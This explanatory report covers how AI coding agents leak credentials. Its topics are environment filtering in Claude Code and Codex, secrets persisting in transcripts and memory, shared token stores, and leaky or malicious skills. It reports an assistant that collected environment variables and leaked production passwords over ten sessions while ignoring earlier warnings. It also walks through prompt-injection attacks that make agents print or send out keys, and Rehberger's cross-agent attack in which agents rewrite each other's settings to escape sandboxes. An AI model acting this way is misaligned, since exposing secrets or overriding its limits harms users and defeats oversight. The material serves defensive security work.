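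Guan's criticism of the `ps` fix seems right. `ps` conveniently shows other processes' environments, but on Linux it reads them from `/proc`, as can any other program that can open files. Guan recommended giving a review agent only the tools it needs. Guan thinks the deeper fault is that agents have powerful tools and secrets "in the same runtime that processes untrusted user input", and expects the same problem in agents that read Slack messages, email or Jira tickets.

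Some defenses now keep secrets away from the agent or the processes it starts. Claude Code has a setting that removes credentials from the environments of its child processes. Anthropic's GitHub action, claude-code-action, turns this setting on automatically when a repository's owner configures the action to accept requests from people without write access. GitHub has also designed a version of its agent system in which the agent's container holds no secrets.

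### Allowlists and blocklists

A harness can filter environment variables before it starts a command. It can pass the command only the variables on an allowlist, or use a blocklist to remove those that look like secrets, usually identified by name.

Suppose the user's terminal has five environment variables. The blocklist removes any variable whose name contains KEY, SECRET or TOKEN. The allowlist is the "core" set in OpenAI's Codex, which *Codex CLI Shell Environment Policy* (Vaughan, 2026) lists as `PATH`, `HOME`, `USER`, `SHELL`, `TERM` and the language settings.

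| Variable | Contents | Blocklist | Allowlist |
|---|---|---|---|
| `PATH` | folders that contain commands | keeps | keeps |
| `CLOUD_API_KEY` | the cloud key | removes | removes |
| `GITHUB_TOKEN` | the Git token | removes | removes |
| `DB_URL` | a database address with a password in it | keeps | removes |
| `KEYBOARD_LAYOUT` | "us" | removes | removes |

The blocklist removes a harmless keyboard setting because its name contains "KEY", but it lets the database password through. *The Shell Snapshot Blind Spot* (Vaughan, 2026) gives the same warning about database connection strings. Adding "URL" to the blocklist would catch this password, but it would also remove many ordinary web addresses and still miss a password in a variable called `PGPASSWORD`. With the allowlist, nobody has to guess which names are secret, but a build may fail because it needs a variable that nobody listed.

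Bernstein, a program that starts coding agents from several makers, uses allowlists to limit each agent's environment variables to a base set plus those listed for its type. For example, Claude Code gets `ANTHROPIC_API_KEY`, Codex gets OpenAI's key and two related settings, and an unrecognized agent gets no API keys. This would keep the example laptop's cloud key from reaching the coding agent at all. An allowlist can still include keys an agent doesn't need. The coding agent Aider gets keys for Anthropic, OpenAI and Azure even if the user has chosen only one of them.

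The sandboxing tool Assay filters environment variables by name pattern by default. Its *Environment Filtering Reference* rates this default as medium security, suitable for trusted code, and recommends a strict mode for untrusted code. Patterns are easy to get wrong, even in the reference's own examples. It lists `AWS_SECRET_ACCESS_KEY` under the pattern `*_SECRET`, but the name ends in `_KEY`, so that pattern alone wouldn't match it if Assay applies it literally.

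### Current defaults in Claude Code and Codex

Claude Code passes credentials to its child processes unless the user sets `CLAUDE_CODE_SUBPROCESS_ENV_SCRUB` to 1. This setting removes credentials from the environments of shell commands, hooks (commands that the harness runs at fixed points in a session) and local MCP servers. Claude Code recognizes a credential by the variable's name or value, so it may catch a password in `DB_URL` that a filter checking only names would miss.

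The scrub leaves GitHub tokens and proxy settings in place because commands that push code or connect through a company's proxy would fail without them. On the example laptop, a GitHub token in the environment would still reach the weather script. A proxy address can also contain a username and password.

Codex has a more detailed system, the shell environment policy. OpenAI's *Advanced Configuration* explains that the user first chooses a starting set: `all` for every variable, `core` for the minimal set or `none` for an empty environment. Codex can then remove variables whose names contain KEY, SECRET or TOKEN, followed by any that match patterns the user excludes, such as `AWS_*`. Next, it adds values the user has set explicitly. Finally, if the user has written an allowlist, Codex drops every variable that isn't on it.

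The default starting set is `all`, though early versions of Codex used `core`. The setting that controls the name filter, `ignore_default_excludes`, is easy to misread because `false` turns the filter on. In May 2026, OpenAI's *Sample Configuration* gave the default as `false`, and Vaughan described the filter as automatic. By September, the Chinese edition, *示例配置*, gave the default as `true`, which means that Codex skips the filter and commands receive every variable. It isn't clear whether OpenAI changed the program or corrected its description. Setting the value to `false` explicitly, as the sample file does, turns the filter on whatever the default is.

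Codex has separate settings for MCP servers and shell commands. According to OpenAI's *Configuration Reference*, users can name the additional variables that each local server may receive. For example, a GitHub server can receive the Git token while a weather server started by the same harness receives no additional variables. The shell policy is coarser because it gives every command the same variables.

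### What filtering leaves open

Filtering removes a secret only from the child process's copy of the environment. The harness keeps its own copy, and on Linux a command running under the same account can usually read it from `/proc` unless something else isolates the two processes. This may be how Copilot's filter failed in Comment and Control. Codex also needs some tokens in its own environment, because it can read the bearer token for a remote MCP server from a variable there.

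Removing a token from the environment usually leaves the file it was loaded from readable. A script that can't find `CLOUD_API_KEY` in its environment can look in `~/.zshrc` or the project's `.env` file. Some variables contain only the path to a secret, such as `GOOGLE_APPLICATION_CREDENTIALS`, which Google's software uses to find a key file. Removing the variable doesn't protect that file.

A harness can keep its own API key out of the environment by running a helper command that fetches the key when needed. Claude Code supports this through its `apiKeyHelper` setting. But an agent with a shell tool may be able to run the helper too, as with Oliveira and Fiser's keychain script.

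Filters also break tools that need a token. Vaughan points to a bug report in which programs that depended on `GITHUB_TOKEN` or `SENTRY_API_TOKEN` failed without a clear error because Codex had removed the variable. The simplest fix is to add the token back. But a filter that applies a single policy to all commands can't give the Git token to Git alone, so every shell command in the session receives it, including the weather script.

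Codex cloud, OpenAI's hosted version of Codex, makes secrets available only while a setup script prepares the environment, for example by downloading private packages, and removes them before the agent starts work. A prompt injection that reaches the agent afterwards can't read the secrets from environment variables, but it could still find any that the setup script saved in a file. The agent can't use the removed secrets either, so this doesn't help with tasks that need them, such as deploying code to a server.

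Codex can save a snapshot of the shell's environment so that repeated commands start faster. Vaughan reported in July 2026 that these snapshots store API keys on disk in plain text, and that the shell environment policy doesn't apply when Codex creates them. Even if a user removes the cloud key from the environment of every command Codex runs, a snapshot could still save a plaintext copy of it.

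## How tokens pass between agents and sessions

A shell snapshot can write a secret to disk even if the model never reads it. Agents make more copies during ordinary work, because the harness saves whatever an agent reads and later sessions can use what it saved.

### From a configuration file to another agent

Suppose the coding agent on the example laptop needs to know which region the user's cloud servers run in. The answer is one line in a configuration file that also contains the cloud key. The agent prints the whole file, and the key can then spread as follows:

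1. The harness adds the printed file to the conversation. A model keeps nothing between requests, so the harness normally sends the conversation again each time it calls the model. If the task takes 30 more calls, the model's provider receives the key 30 times.
2. The harness saves the conversation, including the key, in the session's transcript on disk.
3. The agent writes a memory file, which is a set of notes that the harness loads into later sessions. It notes the command that deployed the project successfully, and the command includes the key.
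4. A week later, the user starts a new session. The harness loads the notes, so the key enters a conversation in which nobody opened the configuration file.
5. The new session gives part of the work to a subagent and includes the command in its instructions. The mail agent, which runs under the same account, can also find the key by searching the coding agent's transcripts or notes.

A permission rule that stops agents from opening the configuration file doesn't cover the transcript or the notes. By step 4 the agent doesn't need to open a file because the token is already in its conversation, so a prompt injection only has to make the agent repeat it.

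When a conversation gets too long for the model, many harnesses replace the older part with a summary. The summary may leave out the key, or copy it because the task seems to need it. Either way, the saved transcript can still contain the key in the original output.

If the user now deletes the key from the configuration file, copies remain in the notes, both sessions' transcripts and the subagent's transcript. The model's provider may have records too. Finding all of these is slow, and revoking the key is safer because it makes every copy useless at once.

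OpenClaw's *Secrets, storage, and logs* warns that transcripts can contain pasted secrets, file contents and command output. OpenClaw saves them to continue sessions later and, optionally, to index them for the agent's memory. An index can make an old token easier to find by accident, since an agent's search about deployment may return it. OpenClaw's tool sandbox folders can also accumulate copies of files.

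OpenClaw redacts its logs and transcripts, and users can't turn this off. They can add patterns for tokens and internal addresses that the standard filter doesn't recognize. But redaction by pattern has the same gaps as the secret scanners that Apiiro tested. OpenClaw also advises users to delete old transcripts they don't need. Deleting them removes the copies on the laptop, but not the ones people have already stored in public repositories.

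### The assistant that leaked secrets over ten sessions

Udinmwen reported in November 2026 that a coding assistant had read whole configuration files over ten sessions. During a routine code review, the assistant failed to find its own configuration file and collected the computer's environment variables instead. It leaked HR tokens and working passwords, including some for production systems, and later admitted the leak.

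Udinmwen attributes this to agents lacking institutional memory and ignoring past warnings. This fits how sessions work. If a user tells an agent to stop printing configuration files, the next session won't include that warning unless someone puts it in a file that the harness loads. The secrets that the agent already printed remain in the first session's transcript.

The assistant's admission is weak evidence by itself, because models often agree when a user accuses them of something. Saved transcripts and logs are better evidence of what an agent read. The behavior is plausible even without the admission, because printing a whole file is the easiest way to find one setting, and the agent sees nothing in the output to indicate that it has done harm.

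Putting the warning in the project's instructions would include it in every session, but a model can still fail to follow it. A permission rule is more reliable because the harness enforces it. Giving the agent a command that returns one named setting, or only the names of the variables, also helps because the agent then doesn't need to print their values.

### Separate token stores under one account

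OpenClaw can run several agents, each with its own workspace, sessions and logins. According to *OAuth*, in the documentation for version 2026.5.7, OpenClaw stores each agent's API keys and OAuth tokens in a separate `auth-profiles.json` file. *Secrets, storage, and logs* describes a newer layout in which each agent has a database instead. This database also holds the agent's sessions and transcripts, so anyone who copies it to read an old conversation also gets the login tokens.

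The separate stores mainly hold logins for model providers. When a user connects an MCP server through OAuth, OpenClaw puts the access and refresh tokens in one database for the whole installation, `state/openclaw.sqlite`. Tokens for outside services such as a mailbox or a document store can therefore be in the same database, whichever agent uses them.

In OpenClaw, an agent without its own login uses the main agent's. It reads the token from the main agent's store without copying it, which OpenClaw calls read-through inheritance. If the access token has expired, OpenClaw refreshes it and writes the new one to the main agent's store.

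This design is mostly for reliability. Some providers cancel the old refresh token when they issue a new one, so if two programs each have a copy, the first to refresh logs the other out. When OpenClaw's users logged in through both OpenClaw and another coding tool, one of the two later lost its login without an obvious cause. Keeping a single copy avoids the problem and leaves fewer tokens to steal, but the secondary agent still acts with the main agent's login.

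OpenClaw can also reuse logins from other products. If a user has already logged in to OpenAI's Codex, OpenClaw can use that login to fill one of its own empty profiles, and during setup it can reuse a Claude login that it finds on the machine. Its Codex supervision feature can also copy part of a saved Codex conversation into an OpenClaw chat. These features rely on the same account-wide access that a malicious program can use.

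For people who want their work and personal accounts "to never interact", OpenClaw recommends two agents with separate sessions, credentials and workspaces. This stops the harness from picking the wrong login by mistake, but an agent with a shell tool can still open the other agent's store, since both run under the user's account. *Secrets, storage, and logs* more cautiously advises users to treat disk access as the trust boundary, and to run agents under separate operating-system users or on separate machines for stronger isolation.

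Some setups don't give agents separate logins. scitex-agent-container's *Claude Code credential & settings files* describes a group of four computers that each run several Claude Code agents in terminal windows. All the agents on a computer use one Claude login and inherit the same credential file. The project's monitoring tool is allowed to read only two harmless values from that file, the subscription type and the usage tier, and it checks its output for anything that looks like a token. This keeps tokens out of the monitoring data, but the agents still share a file that the project describes as the most sensitive material on the computer.

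### Twenty credentials or four

Restricting each agent to its own store reduces the number of credentials an attacker gets by taking over one agent. Suppose a user runs five agents, each with four credentials that no other agent uses. An attacker who takes over one agent gets 5 × 4 = 20 credentials if every agent can read every store, but only 4 if each agent can read only its own.

If *n* agents have *k* credentials each, an attacker who compromises one agent gets *nk* credentials when the agents share them and *k* when they don't. With four credentials per agent, adding a sixth agent to the shared arrangement raises the loss from 20 credentials to 24, even if the attacker never touches the new agent.

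Partial separation gives a result in between. Suppose each of five agents keeps two credentials in a private store and two in a database that all five can read. Compromising one agent then exposes 12 credentials, the agent's own 2 private ones and all 10 in the database. An OpenClaw user who isolates each agent's own store but leaves the database of MCP tokens open to all of them is in roughly this position.

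Shared stores also make each credential more likely to leak. Suppose, for illustration, that each of five agents has a 2% chance of being taken over in a year, independently of the others. A credential in one agent's private store then has a 2% chance of leaking that year. In a store shared by all five, it leaks if an attacker takes over any of them, which has a probability of 1 − 0.98⁵, or about 9.6%. For 20 credentials, the expected number leaked per year rises from 0.4 to 1.9.

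Real agents don't fit these assumptions exactly. If the user installs the same malicious skill in all five agents, the attacker gets all 20 credentials even from private stores. If all five agents use the same four credentials, as agents with a common login partly do, the attacker gets four under either arrangement, and the user has to interrupt every agent to replace the credentials. The loss of four can also grow, because a mailbox token may let the attacker reset the passwords of other accounts.

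### Agents that change each other's settings

An agent that can't read another agent's tokens may still be able to change how that agent behaves. Security researcher Johann Rehberger described this in 2025 in Embrace The Red's *Cross-Agent Privilege Escalation*. The problem affects developers who use two coding agents on the same project, for example to have one review the other's code.

Rehberger had earlier shown that several coding agents, including GitHub Copilot and Amazon's Kiro, could edit their own security settings. An attacker could therefore run code by using a prompt injection to make an agent approve its own commands or add a malicious MCP server. After these disclosures, vendors began requiring the user's permission before agents could overwrite their configuration.

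The protection left other files writable, including the settings of other agents. Copilot keeps many of its settings in the project's `.vscode` folder, while Claude Code reads MCP settings from `.mcp.json` and instructions from `CLAUDE.md`. Rehberger found that Copilot could still create or change Claude Code's files, so a prompt injection in Copilot could plant settings that Claude Code would act on the next time the developer used it. Claude Code could then change Copilot's settings. Rehberger describes this as agents "freeing" each other from their sandboxes.

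How much an attacker gains by planting settings depends on the restrictions on each agent. If neither agent on the example laptop has a sandbox, either can already read the other's token files, so planting settings adds little. The attack matters more when the first agent may only write inside the project folder and the second has full access to the user's account. Writing a small text file then lets the attacker run code as a child process of the second harness, where it can inherit any tokens in that harness's environment.

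Rehberger reported the demonstration to Microsoft, which didn't consider it severe enough for an immediate fix but said it might improve its protections. Microsoft could have made Copilot ask the user before writing to Claude Code's files, but a list of protected files would need updating whenever another company launched an agent or moved its settings. Rehberger's most practical suggestion is that agents ask before writing to any file or folder whose name begins with a dot, because most tools keep their settings there. This requires no such list, but it would miss instruction files such as `CLAUDE.md` and `AGENTS.md`. Rehberger also recommends putting each agent's configuration where other agents can't easily reach it, and having agents propose changes to files before making them.

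The agent that reads a settings file can protect itself too, by trusting the file less. OpenClaw loads `.env` files from a project folder but ignores certain entries in them:

- API keys for model providers, so that a project can't switch the user to an attacker's account.
- Settings that change where OpenClaw sends its requests.
- Any variable whose name begins with `OPENCLAW_`, which covers settings that OpenClaw may add in future.

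This is a sensible precaution against a downloaded project or one that another agent has altered. But OpenClaw still accepts the same entries from its own folder in the user's home directory, so an agent that can write there can change them, as the npm package in Mitiga's attack did with Claude Code's global settings.

### When several people use one agent

The agents described so far each work for one person, but a company may connect a single agent to its Slack workspace, where any employee can send it requests. OpenClaw warns that every permitted sender can then get the agent to use its tools, within the agent's policy. For example, an employee with no access to the company's cloud account could have the agent restart a server there, using the agent's token without ever seeing it. A prompt injection from one sender can also affect files and other state that the other senders depend on.

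OpenClaw considers a shared agent acceptable if everyone who uses it belongs to the same trusted group and the agent does only company work. It recommends running such an agent on a dedicated machine with dedicated accounts and no personal logins. For people who don't trust each other equally, it recommends separate agents with few tools.

Hosted services can have the same weakness between a single company's agents. The Hacker News' *Rogue Agent Flaw Could Have Let Attackers Hijack Google Dialogflow CX Chatbots* (2026) describes a flaw that the security company Varonis found in Google's service for building chatbots. It affected agents that ran custom Python code. Someone with permission to edit one such agent could take over others in the same Google Cloud project, read their live conversations and send messages in their name. A message could ask a customer to re-enter a password, so the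 attacker wouldn't need to find a stored credential.

### Three ways to mix up customers

On the laptop, the operating system at least keeps Alice's account separate from Bob's. A hosted service often handles requests from many customers in one program, under one system account and with one database. File permissions can't separate these customers, so the program's code has to establish who owns each session and check that ownership whenever it reads or writes data.

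Three flaws in Agno, PraisonAI and Writer, published between October 2025 and July 2026, show different ways that token handling can fail. Agno and PraisonAI are code frameworks that developers use to build agent services. Writer is a generative AI platform for large companies.

| Product | Cause | What could leak | Tokens included? | Fix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agno | simultaneous runs saved state to the wrong session | data in the session's state | if the application put them there | version 2.2.2 |
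| PraisonAI | agents with the same ID shared a record | system prompts and conversation history | if the prompts or history contained them | version 1.5.115 |
| Writer | a preview service passed on the visitor's session cookie | access to the visitor's account | yes, the session token | Writer patched the flaw |

### Agno's race condition

Each session in an Agno application can have a state, which holds values that the agent and its tools use, such as a customer's name or order. According to NIST's *CVE-2025-64168 Detail* (2025), versions 2.0.0 to 2.2.1 could save this state to the wrong session when many requests arrived at once. One user could then see another's data.

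The cause was a race condition, a fault in which the result depends on the order in which simultaneous operations run. Many servers handle requests in threads, parallel lines of work that share one program's memory. In a typical case, Alice's run puts her state in a variable that Bob's run also uses, and Bob's run overwrites it with his state before hers finishes. Alice's run then saves the variable under her session ID, so her record contains Bob's data even though both users logged in properly and both session IDs were correct.

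A developer, arun477, had already reported the symptom on Agno's forum. In *Session state contamination happening in concurrent agno agent instants*, two sessions had different IDs and correct chat histories but the same state. This happened with threads but not with separate processes, which have their own memory, so the developer suspected that the agents were sharing memory. OSV's *GHSA-vw84-hprm-cxmm* (2025), a copy of the security advisory, rates the flaw as difficult to exploit because it depends on timing. But in this developer's setup, the states got mixed up most of the time without an attacker.

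The advisory mentions user data but not tokens. SentinelOne's *CVE-2025-64168* advises developers to rotate any tokens their application may have stored in session state. Storing a token there is convenient because every tool that needs it can find it. If Bob's access token ended up in Alice's session, her agent could send it with its next request. The outside service would accept it, and Alice would be acting on Bob's account without either of them knowing.

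Agno fixed the flaw in version 2.2.2, released on October 29, 2025. The update prevents new mix-ups but doesn't identify which saved records already contain someone else's data, so SentinelOne also recommends checking sessions from periods when several users were active at once. Developers who couldn't update immediately could stop passing in the state and instead have each run load it using a session ID that the service had authenticated.

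Login checks couldn't have caught this error, because the mix-up happened after login. Each run has to keep its state in memory that no other run can change, and save that state under the session ID it was loaded from. A week later, Agno moved toward this arrangement by introducing an object that carries the session's state through every step of a run (*Unified RunContext streamlines orchestration across tools, hooks, and functions*, 2025). Agno presented it as a way to simplify code and reduce wiring errors, not as a security measure, and developers have to add it to their own functions.

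Agents sometimes need to share a session so that one can hand a task to another without losing its history. Agno's *Maintain context across agents with shared sessions* (2025) announced this feature in the same release as the fix. The feature isn't a flaw, because the developer decides which agents take part. But if the session's state contains a token, every agent that joins can get it, including those that don't need it for their part of the task.

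### PraisonAI's shared ledger

PraisonAI had a component called MultiAgentLedger, which stored each agent's system prompt (the developer's standing instructions to the model) and conversation history under the agent's ID. When a program requested the record for an ID, the component returned the existing record, or created one if there was none. It never checked whether the program requesting a record was the one that had created it.

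OSV's *GHSA-766v-q9x3-g744* (2026) warns that an attacker could therefore register an agent under a victim's ID and get the victim's record. Two customers could also share a record by accident if both called their agent "assistant" and the service used that name as the ID. The same ID led to the same record every time, whereas the mix-up in Agno depended on timing.

VulnCheck's *PraisonAI* lists system prompts and conversation history as the exposed data. Neither advisory mentions tokens, but an agent's history may well contain some, for the same reasons that transcripts on a laptop may. If a customer's agent printed a configuration file containing credentials, and the service recorded the output in the ledger, anyone who shared the ledger could read them.

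It is unclear how many services were at risk. The advisory lists every version of the package before 1.5.115 as affected, but the code it points to is in the project's folder of examples. A service would expose its customers to one another only if it served them all together through the component or code copied from it. Developers who copied the example face a greater risk because updating the package doesn't change their copy.

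Warnings also spread slowly. GitHub published the advisory on April 8, 2026, but the flaw did not enter the main international catalog of vulnerabilities until June 18, according to Lutra Security's *CVE-2026-56077* (2026). A security tool that relied only on that catalog could not have flagged the flaw during those ten weeks.

The advisory recommends that applications enforce unique IDs, or that the ledger report an error when someone tries to reuse one. Either would stop the collision, but a unique name doesn't prove who owns the record, because names are easy to guess and appear in logs and settings. A hosted service should file each record under both the customer and the agent, take the customer's identity from the login, and refuse any request for an agent that doesn't belong to that customer. Two customers can then both have an agent called "assistant".

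The same mistake is possible with identifiers that nobody could guess. The Hacker News (2026) reported flaws that the security company Zafran had found in Dify, another platform for building AI applications. A user could open a colleague's file by attaching the file's unique identifier to a request. Other flaws let people preview documents that other customers had uploaded. A long random identifier makes a file hard to find by chance, but anyone who sees a link or log containing the identifier can use it, so the service still has to check that the user may open the file.

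### Writer's preview service

Writer lets people preview what an agent has built, and the preview's code runs in a sandbox that belongs to the customer who made it. Because of a flaw, when a visitor opened a preview, Writer forwarded the browser's request to that sandbox with the visitor's session cookie still attached. One customer's code could therefore receive the login of a person from another company.

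A browser automatically attaches a site's cookies to requests. Writer's servers needed the cookie to recognize the visitor, but the sandbox did not. The token would have leaked even if the sandbox had worked perfectly, because Writer's service delivered it to the code inside.

Sand Security found the flaw, named it WriteOut and said an attacker needed "nothing more than a link". The Hacker News' *Sandbox Security* reported in July 2026 that anyone who obtained the token could take over the visitor's Writer account, including its private chats and documents. The account could also give access to agents' settings, connectors to other services and credentials for language models, so an attacker with one session token could gain several longer-lived credentials.

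Sand Security also said that an outsider could take over any organization on Writer. This would require an administrator of that organization to open the link, since an ordinary employee's token gives the attacker only that employee's access. That is easier than it may sound, because the attacker can send the link to many people and needs only one administrator to open it.

Writer has patched the flaw. The usual defenses in such a service are to remove cookies and authorization headers before forwarding a request, and to put previews on a separate web domain so that the browser never sends the login cookie there. Doing both is safer because a developer who later adds a route to the sandbox may forget to remove the cookie. Wherever the previews run, the service has to decide which recipients may have the visitor's token. A visitor's permission to view a page doesn't give the page's author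 permission to use the visitor's login. A patch also doesn't cancel tokens that someone has already copied, so the service has to end the affected sessions and replace any credentials that those accounts could reach.

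## What third-party skills can read and what they leak

Writer's preview service sent visitors' tokens to code that another customer had written. On a laptop, users bring in other people's code when they install a skill. The skill's scripts run with the user's permissions, so they can read every credential on the example laptop. In 2026, several research teams measured how often skills leak credentials and tried to determine whether the leaks were intentional.

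### How an agent loads and runs a skill

A skill is a folder of files. The main file, `SKILL.md`, has a short header with the skill's name and description, followed by instructions in ordinary language. The folder may also contain scripts, reference documents and a list of software packages that the scripts need. *Carried-Over and Agent-Native Threats in the Supply Chain of LLM Agent Skills* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2026) examined all 48,682 skills that were on ClawHub, the public marketplace for OpenClaw skills, in March 2026. Of these skills, 44.3% contained executable code and the rest contained only text.

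To install a skill, the user or the agent copies the folder to a place where the harness looks for skills. The harness then loads it in stages, as Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) explain in *Agent Skills in the Wild*, so that a large collection of skills doesn't fill the model's context. For the weather skill, this works as follows:

1. At the start of a session, the harness gives the model only the name and description of each skill.
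2. The user asks about the weather in Leeds. The model picks the weather skill, and the harness adds the full `SKILL.md` to the conversation.
3. The instructions contain a command with a placeholder, such as `python3 scripts/forecast.py "<city>"`. The model fills in "Leeds" and asks the harness to run the command.
4. The harness runs the script under the user's account, collects everything it prints, including error messages, and adds this output to the conversation.

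Some skills include an installation script. Claude Code doesn't run these scripts automatically, but the model may run an installation command if `SKILL.md` includes an instruction to do so. Li and colleagues looked for risky commands, such as one that downloads a script from the internet and immediately runs it. They estimate that about 910 skills had a risky command in `SKILL.md` and about 40 had one in an installation script, so checking only the installation scripts would miss most of them.

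### Why the instructions and scripts need checking together

A skill's instructions and its code can each seem harmless when read separately. In *From Instructions to Exploits*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) describe a skill for editing PowerPoint files. Its instructions require the agent to run a backup script after every save, and the script uploads the presentation to a fixed web address. Backups are normal and many legitimate scripts upload files, so a reader has to look at the instructions and the code together to see that the skill sends every edited presentation to a stranger. The skill comes from a repository named `promptinject-agent-skills`, so it is probably a demonstration rather than an attack on real users, but a real attack could work the same way.

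Chen and colleagues judged that 397 of their 520 leaking skills (76.3%) leaked through instructions and code together, 107 through code alone and 16 through instructions alone. In *Do Not Mention This to the User* (2026), Liu, Chen and colleagues labeled 632 harmful elements in skills they had confirmed as malicious, and 84.2% of these were in `SKILL.md`, where a scanner that reads only code can't find them.

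### How Chen and colleagues searched for leaks

Chen and colleagues carried out the most detailed study of credential leaks in skills. They started from SkillsMP, a marketplace that listed 170,226 skills on February 12, 2026, and took a random sample of 17,022, or 10%. They then narrowed the sample in four stages:

1. They searched each skill for words such as "token", the prefixes of well-known API keys, and code that reads environment variables. About half of the skills, 8,679, contained at least one match.
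2. They checked the context of each match. In instructions, they looked for nearby words about sending or storing the secret, and for phrases typical of prompt injection or of tricking a user into revealing a password. In code, they looked for secrets passed to functions that print, write files or use the network. This left 3,156 skills.
3. They ran these skills with Claude Code in isolated containers that held mock credentials, each with a marker that identified the skill. Every skill ran three times with an ordinary request and three times under attack. In the attack runs, something the skill read during its work, such as a web page, told the agent to output the API key. A skill stayed in the study if it showed signs of a leak in at least two ordinary runs or one attack run, and 1,427 did.
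4. Three researchers reviewed all 1,427 by hand, comparing what each skill did with what its documentation promised.

| When credentials left the skill | Harmless | Negligent | Malicious |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under attack, and in at most one ordinary run | 0 | 237 | 0 |
| In ordinary runs and under attack | 0 | 19 | 72 |
| In ordinary runs only | 907 | 181 | 11 |
| Total | 907 | 437 | 83 |

The 907 harmless skills sent a credential where their documentation said they would, because their tasks required it. The other 520 make up 3.1% of the sample. If the sample is representative, SkillsMP had about 5,200 leaking skills at the time.

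### Printing a token gives it to the model

The most common mistake was printing or logging a secret. Chen and colleagues found 1,708 issues in the 520 skills, 1,371 of them in the negligent ones. Printing and logging account for 1,007 of those 1,371, or 73.5%, and affect 352 skills. The same 1,007 are 59% of all 1,708 issues, though other authors sometimes quote the 73.5% as a share of all the leaks.

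Programmers often print values to check a script as they write it. If the script prints a token, a programmer who runs it in a terminal sees the token on their own screen, but when an agent runs it, the harness adds the output to the conversation. The token then spreads the same way as the cloud key from the printed configuration file, and an attacker can later use prompt injection to tell the model to repeat it.

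One of the negligent skills, `google-workspace`, connects an agent to Google's office software. Its code prints both the user's access token and refresh token. Chen and colleagues confirmed in their sandbox that an attacker could extract them through indirect prompt injection. The script could have printed "login succeeded" instead, since the model doesn't need either token to continue.

Chen and colleagues recommend that harnesses remove recognizable credentials from output before the model receives it. This would protect users even if a skill's author never fixes it, but it would miss secrets without a known format. OpenClaw's transcript redaction can miss these too.

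### Other ways that skills leak

| What the skill does | Authors | Issues |
|---|---|---|
| Prints or logs a secret | negligent | 1,007 |
| Contains a secret in its code, documentation or settings | negligent | 249 |
| Passes a secret in a command-line argument or web address | negligent | 110 |
| Leaves a secret in a temporary file, cache or command history | negligent | 5 |
| Runs an attacker's code or gives remote access | malicious | 176 |
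| Disguises its code | malicious | 116 |
| Steals keys or tricks the user into giving them up | malicious | 28 |
| Records and sends out data, such as keystrokes | malicious | 12 |
| Uses the computer to mine cryptocurrency | malicious | 4 |
| Keeps access for later | malicious | 1 |

The malicious skill `weather-data-fetcher` resembles the weather skill on the example laptop. According to its description, it fetches weather forecasts, but its JavaScript file also reads the user's credential file and sends the contents to an address the attacker controls. The marketplace has since removed the skill.

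Of the 107 skills with a secret written into them, 72% had signs of AI-assisted programming in their commit messages, such as a mention of Copilot or Claude. Chen and colleagues suggest that coding assistants are spreading the habit of hardcoding secrets. But they don't give the same figure for skills without hardcoded secrets. If most skill authors use coding assistants, the 72% may only reflect how common the assistants are.

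### Weaknesses in the figures

The study ran only the skills its filters selected, so 13,866 of the 17,022 never ran. The filters could miss a leak if the script first copied the secret into another variable, and they relied on keywords for languages other than Python and JavaScript. The sample may therefore contain more than 520 leaking skills.

The attack runs, on the other hand, may have inflated the count, because they test the agent as well as the skill. If Claude Code reads a web page containing "output the API key" and obeys, it might print a key from its environment even though the skill's author made no mistake. Only 200 of the 437 negligent skills leaked consistently in ordinary runs, so at least 152 of the 352 skills in the printing category leaked mainly under attack. Chen and colleagues used only Claude Code with its default settings, and another agent or a newer model might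 resist more or fewer of these attacks.

The paper also calls 466 of the 520 skills (89.6%) exploitable "during normal execution", meaning that a credential reached the skill's output, a file or the network. The credentials in the sandbox were fake, so the figure doesn't show that anyone could use a stolen key to enter a real account. "Normal execution" here can include an attack, since only 283 skills leaked consistently in ordinary runs. A second figure, 92.5%, describes the stage at which the weakness appears. It refers to 481 skills, so it can't be a share of the 466.

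### Fewer printed secrets on ClawHub

Li and colleagues looked for the same mistake on ClawHub and found much less of it. Their automatic search flagged 2,511 skills in which a credential might reach the output. They manually reviewed the 433 with the clearest evidence and confirmed only 22 leaks. Most of the rest printed something harmless, such as the name of a variable or a key with most of its characters hidden. A sample of the less obvious cases suggested about 125 more leaks.

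Together that is roughly 0.3% of ClawHub's skills, compared with the 2.1% that Chen and colleagues found on SkillsMP. Part of the gap may come from differences between the marketplaces. Running a skill can also reveal secrets that appear only at run time, which Li and colleagues' search couldn't detect. Li and colleagues counted only real secret values printed by the skill's own code, whereas Chen and colleagues also counted skills that leak only when attacked. The lower figure is probably a better guide to how often developers leave a token in a print statement, while the higher one covers more of what can go wrong when an agent uses the skill.

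Li and colleagues also confirmed 315 skills in which an honest author's mistake could let an attacker run commands. One skill, `vibe-reading`, sends passages from an e-book to a language model and runs the program the model writes to find the chapters. An attacker can hide instructions in the book telling the model to add harmful code to that program. The code could then read the user's SSH keys, the API key for the model, and secrets that other skills keep in the agent's folder.

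Agents can make the same mistake before the skill starts. In a test of 200 flagged skills with GPT-4o mini, an older OpenAI model, the attacker's command ran in 97 cases. In 95 of these, the agent had put the attacker's text directly into a shell command, and the shell ran the command contained in that text. When Li and colleagues replaced the shell with a tool that passes arguments as plain text, only 10 of the 97 attacks still worked.

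### Repaired skills and surviving copies

Chen and colleagues reported all 520 skills to SkillsMP, which removed the 83 malicious ones. They give two figures for the skills with secrets written into them that don't seem to agree. One passage says that developers remediated 91.6% of the cases, and another refers to "the 107 repositories that removed hardcoded credentials". But 107 is the number of skills that had the problem in the first place. If 98 of them were repaired, the rate would be 91.6%, so 107 probably refers to the affected skills and not the repaired ones. (Repairing 228 of the 249 individual issues would also give 91.6%.)

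Whichever is right, the same secrets remained in more than 50 forks, so the authors also have to revoke them, as with Claude Code's saved approvals. Malicious code spreads the same way. Chen and colleagues found one harmful payload in 330 files across 70 repositories, under 15 different skill names.

Some secrets in skills no longer work, or never did. In *Context Matters*, Holzbauer, Schmidt and colleagues (2026) searched 238,180 skills for credentials and tested those they could. Only 12 worked, including keys for paid AI services. They suggest that developers are more careful because they know their GitHub repositories are public.

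### Why counts of dangerous skills differ

Published estimates of how many skills are dangerous range from well under 1% to more than a quarter, mostly because researchers counted different things.

| Study | Skills examined | What it counted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liu, Wang and colleagues | 31,132, from two marketplaces | any of 14 risky patterns | 26.1% |
| Liu, Chen and colleagues | 98,380, from the same two | malicious behavior, confirmed by running the skill | 157 (0.16%) |
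| Chen and colleagues | 17,022, from SkillsMP | leaks judged deliberate | 83 (0.49%) |
| Zhao and colleagues | 66,157, from ClawHub | malicious skills, confirmed by hand | 627 (0.95%) |

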